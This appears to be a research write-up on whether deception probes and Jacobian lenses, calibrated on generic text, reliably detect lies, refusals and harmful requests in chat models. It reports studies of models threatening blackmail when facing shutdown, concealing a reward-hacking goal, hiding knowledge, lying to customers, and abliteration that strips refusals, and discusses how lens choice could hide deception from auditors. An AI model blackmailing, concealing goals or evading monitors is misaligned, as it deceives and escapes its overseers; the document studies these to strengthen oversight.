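The method of calculating the threshold also affects the measured detection rate. Cooney and colleagues tried to reproduce a probe that Goldowsky-Dill's team had reported as catching at least 96 per cent of deceptive replies at a 1 per cent false alarm rate. They could match the figure only by copying what looked like a discrepancy in the released code. The probe averages its scores over the tokens of a reply, but the code set the threshold from individual token scores, pooled across all the honest replies. When Cooney and colleagues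 instead set the threshold from each reply's average score, keeping the same probe and honest text (replies to Alpaca prompts), detection on the role-play dataset fell from 96 to 73.2 per cent.

Pooling tokens gives long replies more influence, which may explain the drop. Suppose the tokens in 97 honest replies of 200 tokens each score close to 0, and those in three honest replies of 10 tokens each score 1. The high-scoring tokens make up only 0.15 per cent of the pool, so a threshold chosen to let 1 per cent of tokens exceed it will be close to 0. The three short replies, 3 per cent of the total, exceed that threshold, so the alarm is more sensitive than its stated false alarm rate implies.

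A strict threshold can also make a weak probe look useless. Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned models to hide that they knew something, such as the user's gender, and checked the models' written reasoning to make sure they knew it. On these models, the AUC of the same kind of probe fell from 0.91 to 0.75, while its median balanced accuracy at the Alpaca threshold fell from 0.85 to 0.52, barely above chance.

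These numbers could arise even if Alpaca were the right kind of text. If the scores of both classes are Gaussian with equal variance, an AUC of 0.75 corresponds to means 0.95 standard deviations apart. A threshold that flags exactly 1 per cent of the honest replies would then catch about 8.5 per cent of the lies, for a balanced accuracy of 0.54. A threshold halfway between the means would give the same probe a balanced accuracy of 0.68.

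A probe with a single threshold can have very different false alarm rates on different kinds of benign prompts. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes Google's probes for detecting cyberattack requests. The researchers chose each threshold to minimise a weighted sum of errors, in which the false alarm rate on ordinary prompts counted ten times as much as the rate of missed attacks. The text they used to choose the thresholds contained no benign questions about security. At the chosen threshold, the basic linear probe flagged 1.05 per cent of ordinary coding prompts but 11.41 per cent of short, legitimate security questions, such as how a past breach had worked. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which classified the prompts directly and had no threshold to set, flagged 0.3 per cent of the coding prompts and 14.09 per cent of the security questions. Such questions are evidently hard to distinguish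 from attacks with either method, so adding them to the threshold text would reduce false alarms mainly by letting more attacks through.

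## Whether the dependence is greater on deception, refusal and harmful requests

Researchers use Jacobian lenses fitted on generic text to look for lies, refusals and signs of danger in chat models. It is plausible that deception, refusal and harmful requests are rare in generic text and that models process them differently from other text, though the evidence for both claims is indirect. Even if both are true, we need a further assumption about how the processing differs to conclude that a lens averaged over generic text should be less accurate on these cases than on ordinary inputs.

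### How rare such text is

Lies, crimes and threats are common subjects in novels, news and encyclopaedias, but generic text contains few passages in which an assistant responds to a harmful request or misleads its user. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes its calibration text only as resembling pretraining data, so the share of such passages is unclear.

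A small calibration sample may contain no passages involving deception, refusal or harmful requests. If 1 per cent of passages are of this kind, a random sample of 24 has a 79 per cent chance of including none, and a sample of 100 has a 37 per cent chance. A sample of 1,000 will almost certainly include some, but if the share is 0.1 per cent, it also has a 37 per cent chance of including none. At that lower share, one such passage in a sample of 100 counts for ten times its true share. Refit noise could therefore be unusually large along directions that matter only in these passages.

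Raw WikiText also lacks chat formatting, and safety readings often come from positions that belong to the chat template. *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026), for example, takes every reading at the last token before the model's reply. A lens fitted on raw WikiText includes no derivatives from such positions. But harmless requests come in the same template, so the missing format can't by itself make readings worse on harmful requests than on harmless ones. It also doesn't seem to make template positions unreadable. With their default lens, Gurnee and colleagues found that "disclaimer" and "fictional" often ranked highly at the token that opens the assistant's turn when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was playing a character, and not when it was answering as Claude.

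A lens can still give a good reading on rare kinds of text. Protein sequences and faces drawn in text characters must be rare in almost any corpus, yet the Jacobian lens showed a coherent series of intermediate concepts on both, while the logit lens showed mostly noise. When a common concept appears in a rare context, the lens can get the concept's direction from its more common contexts.

### Whether the model processes it differently

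Chat models react to danger in ways that plain text prediction doesn't require. Gurnee and colleagues gave a post-trained model and its base model a message from a user who had taken Tylenol and no longer felt pain. They applied the lens partway through the message, before the user had asked anything. When the dose was 8,000 mg, a dangerous overdose, the lens's top words for the post-trained model included "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING", and when it was a standard 1,000 mg, they included "safely" and "safe". For the base model, the top words were "pain", "now" and "feels" at both doses.

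This is evidence that the activations differ, but the objection holds only if the later layers also respond differently to the same change in an activation. If they respond as usual, the averaged matrix still describes the effect of an unfamiliar activation.

In a more relevant experiment, the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes with no accepted right answer, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. They then made it begin a reply by choosing the option it had rejected. "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens straight after the forced choice. Yet the model went on to argue for the forced choice in 88 per cent of cases, and it never argued for the option it had preferred. When the forced opening was a factual error or a preference that made no sense for the person described, the model defended it only 3 per cent of the time.

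So a direction that usually makes the model more likely to write "BUT" was active, but no objection followed. The direction may have less effect in this context, or something else may have outweighed its usual effect. Measuring the derivative along that direction in these replies would distinguish the two explanations.

### When a rare context reverses the effect

The objection is strongest if the rare context reverses a direction's effect. Suppose the output is y = gh, where the activation h represents how much a passage concerns explosives, y represents how far the model's next words turn to explosives, and g depends on the context. In an encyclopaedia article, a larger h raises y, so g = 1. In a chat where the model is refusing to help with a bomb, a larger h might lower y, so g = −1.

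If g is 1 in 99 per cent of the calibration text and −1 in the rest, the average slope is

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1) = 0.98.

For h = 2 in the rare context, the true output is −2 and the lens gives 1.96. In general, if a share p of the text reverses the effect, the slope is 1 − 2p:

| Share of reversed contexts in the calibration text | Slope | Reading at h = 2 | Error in ordinary contexts | Error in reversed contexts |
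|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98 | 1.96 | 0.04 | 3.96 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 3.6 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 100% | −1 | −2 | 4 | 0 |

Adding a few refusals to the calibration text therefore does little to correct the readings on refusals. The slope has the wrong sign when refusals make up less than half the text, and the signal disappears at exactly half. The context coherence of h on the first text is 0.98, so high coherence on generic text can't rule out a reversal in a rare context.

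The activation might also contain g, for instance if the model already represents that it will refuse. Even then, the lens can't compute y, because a linear map can't multiply g by h. The derivative of y with respect to g is h, so if h averages zero over the calibration text, the lens gives g no weight.

Refusal could also work by addition. Let y = h − r, where r is a separate refusal signal that is large when the model is about to refuse. The slope is then 1 for h and −1 for r in every context, and a lens calibrated on any text that varies both would be right. Prosvirnin and colleagues tested an "abliterated" Qwen3-4B, made by removing a single refusal direction, and it refused none of their 313 harmful prompts. This suggests that refusal depends heavily on one added signal, although that signal could also change the effects of other directions. How much worse a generic lens does on refusals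 depends on the balance between addition and reversal, which can't be inferred from the rarity of refusals.

### Why a general lens may be the right one

Gurnee and colleagues built the lens to capture a general disposition. On this view, a reading of 1.96 in the reversed context is correct, because h is 2 and normally promotes talk of explosives. A lens fitted on refusals would give −2. That is closer to a prediction of what the model is about to do, which its reply already shows.

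The choice of calibration text matters most when a model lies. Suppose a customer asks whether they are owed a refund, and the model has inferred that they are. In honest conversations, that representation leads to "yes". If the model is instructed to deny the refund, the same representation might lead to "no". A lens fitted on honest text would show the concealed "yes", while a lens fitted only on lies of this kind would show "no", the same as the reply. Matching the calibration text to the input could therefore hide the deception from an auditor.

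Whether the generic reading is wrong depends on the question. A direction's usual effect is relevant to what the model represents, but to predict what the representation will do in this conversation, researchers need the direction's effect in this conversation.

This defence assumes that the model represents the concept along the same direction in both contexts. If a model stores a concealed fact along a direction that has no consistent effect in ordinary text, a general lens will miss it. The disposition is also general only relative to some body of text. He and colleagues compared English and Chinese lenses, which ranked different words first even though each averaged over many contexts. An average over encyclopaedia articles may be a poor guide to a chat model's dispositions as an assistant.

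### Safety findings that rest on generic lenses

#### Alignment audits

Gurnee and colleagues applied their lens to a test in which Sonnet 4.5, working as an email assistant, learns that an executive who is having an affair is about to shut it down. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed "leverage", "threat" and "survival", along with "fake" and "fictional". The researchers then removed the directions for a set of words that suggest an artificial scenario. The share of replies in which the model said it was being tested fell from 71 to 3 per cent, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180.

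This result depends less on the calibration text than a list of words from the lens would. A lens fitted on other text might label the same directions differently, but removing them would still change the model's behaviour. However, the experiment compared removing these directions only with leaving the model unchanged. Removing the same number of unrelated directions would show how much of the change came from disturbing the model in general.

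They also examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit biases in the systems that score its answers, and to conceal this. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 lens tokens even on unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared for a comparison model without the hidden goal, or when they used the logit lens on the trained model. A lens fitted on generic text can therefore reveal at least some concealed goals, but the researchers already knew the goal and which words to look for.

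To measure more systematically whether a model recognises a test, they took the average log-probability that the lens gives to "fictional" and "simulation" and subtracted the average for 100 unrelated words. They compared this score with descriptions from a natural-language autoencoder, which turns activations into sentences. The score separated positions where the autoencoder method had flagged test awareness from other positions with an AUC of 0.853. Subtracting the unrelated words removes any shift that affects all words equally, but not one specific to "fictional". Encyclopaedias use that word mainly for characters and places in stories, so a lens fitted on them could weight the word's direction differently from one fitted on conversations about tests.

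#### Recognition of danger

JADR, a protocol from Prosvirnin and colleagues, measures whether a model recognises a harmful request before it replies. They fitted lenses on 100 pretraining-like prompts. At every layer, they took the lens's top 100 tokens and counted how many were on a fixed list of 170 words about refusal, risk and illegality. SafetyAUC is the AUC for separating harmful prompts from benign ones by this count. The 320 benign prompts use alarming words for harmless purposes, so vocabulary alone shouldn't separate the two groups.

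| Model | SafetyAUC | Harmful prompts that got a harmful reply |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.979 | 6.7% |
| Qwen3-4B with extra safety training | 0.976 | 34.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.975 | 2.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.973 | 4.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.895 | 20.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, abliterated | 0.593 | 90.4% |

(An automated grader judged the replies. It may have been too harsh on the model with extra safety training, which tends to offer a safe alternative instead of a plain refusal.)

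Scores near 0.98 are good evidence against the strongest form of the objection, that a generic lens cannot detect harmful requests, but weaker evidence that the choice of calibration text doesn't matter. The word list contains only tokens that had already appeared in lens readings of these models, so it suits lenses of this kind. A lens fitted on conversations might show equally relevant words not on the list, and it would score lower for that reason alone.

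Prosvirnin and colleagues interpret the abliterated model's low score as a loss of danger recognition. But the word list used for scoring mixes words about danger with words about refusal. Abliteration targets refusal, so the score could drop even if the model still recognised every harmful request. Scoring the two groups of words separately would test this.

#### Deceptive agents

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) is mainly a benchmark of customer-service agents, but it includes a small experiment with a ready-made Jacobian lens. The experiment uses 16 pairs of scenarios. In one version of each pair, a short record shows that a customer is entitled to something, and in the other the customer is not entitled to it. The model must answer yes or no, either honestly or under an instruction to deny the claim. The experiment measures the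 lens's score for "yes" minus its score for "no".

In both models tested, Qwen3.5-27B and Llama-3.1-8B, the instruction to deceive made little difference to the margin at the end of the customer's question but lowered it at the first token of the answer. The model is giving its answer at that point, so the drop may reflect the word "no" rather than a change in what the model represents about the customer. The paper calls the analysis exploratory and does not treat the readings as beliefs.

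The readings at the question are more informative. Even under the instruction to deceive, Qwen's margin differed between entitled and unentitled customers, as we would expect if a general lens can show a fact that the model is about to deny. A constant preference for "yes" that came from the calibration text would cancel out in these paired comparisons, but a reversal like the one in the explosives example would not.

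#### False beliefs

In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger trained models to accept any false fact placed inside a special tag in the prompt. They used their count of falsity words to check whether the models still treated these facts as false internally. At the end of the tag, the original Qwen3-8B averaged 0.534 such words for false facts and 0.007 for true ones. After training, the averages were 0.013 and 0.010. They conclude that the trained model does not treat the fact as false internally.

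This null result comes from a lens fitted on 24 generic texts, but two checks support it. When Sutradhar and Roger put false statements in the system prompt without the tag, the trained models averaged 0.31 to 0.34 falsity words, compared with at most 0.01 when the statements were inside the tag. The lens can therefore still detect falsity in these models. They also refitted the lens on each trained model, and the gap between false and true facts inside the tag stayed at or below 0.004.

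The refits used a different model but the same kind of generic text, which doesn't contain the tag. Training taught the model to behave differently only inside the tag. If the model represents falsity along another direction there, the original and refitted lenses could all miss it. Fitting a lens on tagged passages would test this.

A comparison with behaviour gives mixed support. The researchers told the models twice that the false fact was wrong, and recorded how often the models stood by it. A model that had also been trained with reinforcement learning was less likely to stand by facts with more falsity words, with a rank correlation of −0.37. Without reinforcement learning, the correlation was 0.03. Most of the falsity counts were close to zero by then, which leaves little variation to correlate.

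### What a missing word means

A word can be missing from a lens reading for several reasons besides the absence of the concept:

- The concept may have no single-token name.
- The model may carry out the behaviour automatically, without representing it in a form that it could put into words.
- The concept's direction may have a weak, inconsistent or reversed effect in the calibration text.
- The word may rank just below the cut-off, or a synonym may appear that is not on the researcher's list.

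Only the third of these depends directly on the calibration text, although changing the text can also move a word across a cut-off. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that monitoring with the lens is sufficient, partly because well-practised misbehaviour might never appear in the lens's output.

In one of their own tests, an automated auditor examined a conversation in which a user wrote in English about drinking vodka at three in the morning and the model replied in Russian. According to the natural-language autoencoder, the model already represented the user as Russian before the word "vodka". The auditor found no specifically Russian words in the lens output at those positions and concluded that the model had no such representation. The autoencoder is not reliable either and could be wrong, but the absence of Russian words at that layer did not justify the auditor's conclusion.

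If a lens is less sensitive to deception than to other things, missing words lose much more of their value than words that do appear. Suppose a concept is present in half of all cases, and the lens shows the word in 90 per cent of those cases and in 1 per cent of the others. When the word is missing, the chance that the concept is nevertheless present is

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.99) ≈ 9 per cent.

If the lens shows the word in only 40 per cent of the deceptive inputs where the concept is present, the chance that the concept is present when the word does not appear rises to 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.99), or 38 per cent. When the word does appear, the chance that the concept is present hardly changes, falling from 99 to 98 per cent. This problem therefore affects the finding that "reward" and "bias" appeared in a model with a hidden goal much less than the finding that falsity words did not appear.

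A positive control, such as the false statements outside the tag, helps estimate a lens's sensitivity. It is most useful when it resembles the case being studied, because a lens might detect 90 per cent of ordinary falsehoods but far fewer concealed ones.

### Changing the text for harmful requests

Mosafer (2026), in *From Latent Space to Jacobian Space*, changed the calibration text of a lens and measured how well it separated harmful prompts from benign ones, with a score modelled on SafetyAUC. The standard lens came from 100 WikiText passages of 110 words each. The alternatives came from generic sentences and from safety-related prompts. The test covered SmolLM2-135M, a very small model, in its base and tuned versions:

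| Calibration text | Seeds | AUC, tuned model (SD) | AUC, base model (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText | 5 | 0.581 (0.109) | 0.697 (0.045) |
| Generic sentences | 2 | 0.455 (0.010) | 0.488 (0.130) |
| Safety prompts | 2 | 0.556 (0.026) | 0.627 (0.076) |

WikiText gave the best results in both versions of the model, and the safety prompts came second. If generic text made a lens worse at reading harmful requests, the safety prompts should have come first. The gap between WikiText and the other generic text was 0.126 for the tuned model and 0.209 for the base model, larger than the gap between WikiText and the safety prompts.

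None of these differences is reliable. The tuned model's gap between WikiText and the safety prompts is 0.025, compared with a standard deviation of 0.109 across WikiText seeds. The gaps between WikiText and the generic sentences are larger, at about 2.6 standard errors for the tuned model and 2.2 for the base model. Gaps of that size would be suggestive with many seeds, but two seeds give only a very rough estimate of the spread.

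The variation between seeds may also understate the refit noise. Mosafer estimates each Jacobian from eight random vectors, which change with the seed. Refitting on new passages would add more variation.

The list of safety words had a larger effect than the text. When Mosafer rescored the readings of eight models with 200 random halves of the list, the AUC shifted by as much as 0.37. In the largest pair of models, with 1.5 billion parameters each, the tuned version had a higher AUC than the base version with all 200 half-lists. In the three smaller pairs, including the one in the table, the two versions kept the order they had with the full list in only 54 to 109 of the 200.

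The type of lens also matters. By default, these lenses count only effects on the current token position, whereas the usual Jacobian lens includes later positions. In a single run that included later positions, the WikiText lens's AUC rose to 0.675 for the tuned model and was 0.668 for the base model. For the tuned model, including later positions made a bigger difference than the choice between WikiText and the safety prompts.

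More precise numbers wouldn't be enough to answer the main question either. The AUC combines the readings of harmful and benign prompts, so a change in it doesn't show which group's readings changed. Several of the tuned model's scores are also close to chance, so there was little signal that a change of text could improve or damage. The models in the JADR study, which have 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, would make a better test.

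### A test with matched inputs

To test whether the dependence is greater on safety-related inputs, one would fit lenses on two kinds of calibration text and compare how much their outputs differ, beyond refit noise, on safety-related inputs and on matched benign inputs. He et al. propose varying how often the calibration text discusses oversight. This would supply the lenses, but the comparison also needs the benign inputs.

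Let A be generic text and B be conversations that involve deception or harmful requests. Fit two lenses on independent samples of each, all of the same size. For an activation h, a lens produces the vector Ĵh before normalisation. This vector is linear in Ĵ, so the noise correction for matrices also works for readings:

D(h) = ‖(Ĵ_A1 − Ĵ_B1)h‖² − ½‖(Ĵ_A1 − Ĵ_A2)h‖² − ½‖(Ĵ_B1 − Ĵ_B2)h‖².

On average, D(h) equals the squared difference that unlimited text of each kind would give. Dividing it by the squared size of the reading keeps large activations from dominating. The quantity of interest is then the average of D on safety inputs minus its average on benign ones. With invented numbers:

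| Inputs | Difference between A and B | Between two A fits | Between two B fits | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-related | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Matched benign | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.22 |

In this example, the raw gap between the two groups of inputs is 0.10, but only 0.03 remains after the correction, so most of the apparent extra dependence is noise. It would be useful to measure top-token disagreement as well, because people interpret a lens by reading the words it outputs.

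The benign inputs should match the safety inputs in length, language, chat format and token position. For top-token disagreement, the gaps between the leading scores should also be similar, since small changes can reverse a near-tie. Harmless requests with alarming words seem a good match for harmful requests, because harmfulness probes have failed on them. For deception, one could pair the same customer record with an honest and a dishonest instruction, as in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives*, but its 16 scenarios would be too few. With 300 inputs in each group and disagreement rates near 40 per cent, the difference between the two rates has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. JADR's 313 harmful and 320 benign prompts would be about enough to detect a difference of 8 to 10 points.

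If A is raw WikiText and B is chats about harmful requests, they differ in format as well as subject. Adding lenses fitted on a third kind of calibration text, harmless chats, would help separate the effects of format and subject. Fitting two lenses on each kind of text, six in all, would take about 66 GPU-hours for a 9-billion-parameter model at the rate that He and colleagues report for 100 prompts.

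The result might still not be specific to safety topics. Lenses fitted on chess commentary and on general prose might also disagree more about chess than about matched inputs on other subjects. Repeating the comparison with a specialised but harmless subject, such as chess, would show whether readings on deception and refusal depend on the calibration text more than readings on another narrow topic do.

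A positive difference would show that the choice of text matters more on safety inputs, but not which lens to trust there. Swapping each lens's directions for "harmful" and "harmless", with refits as a control, could help determine which to trust. If swapping the safety lens's directions switched the model between refusing and helping much more often than swapping the generic lens's did, the generic lens would be less reliable for identifying what determines whether the model refuses.
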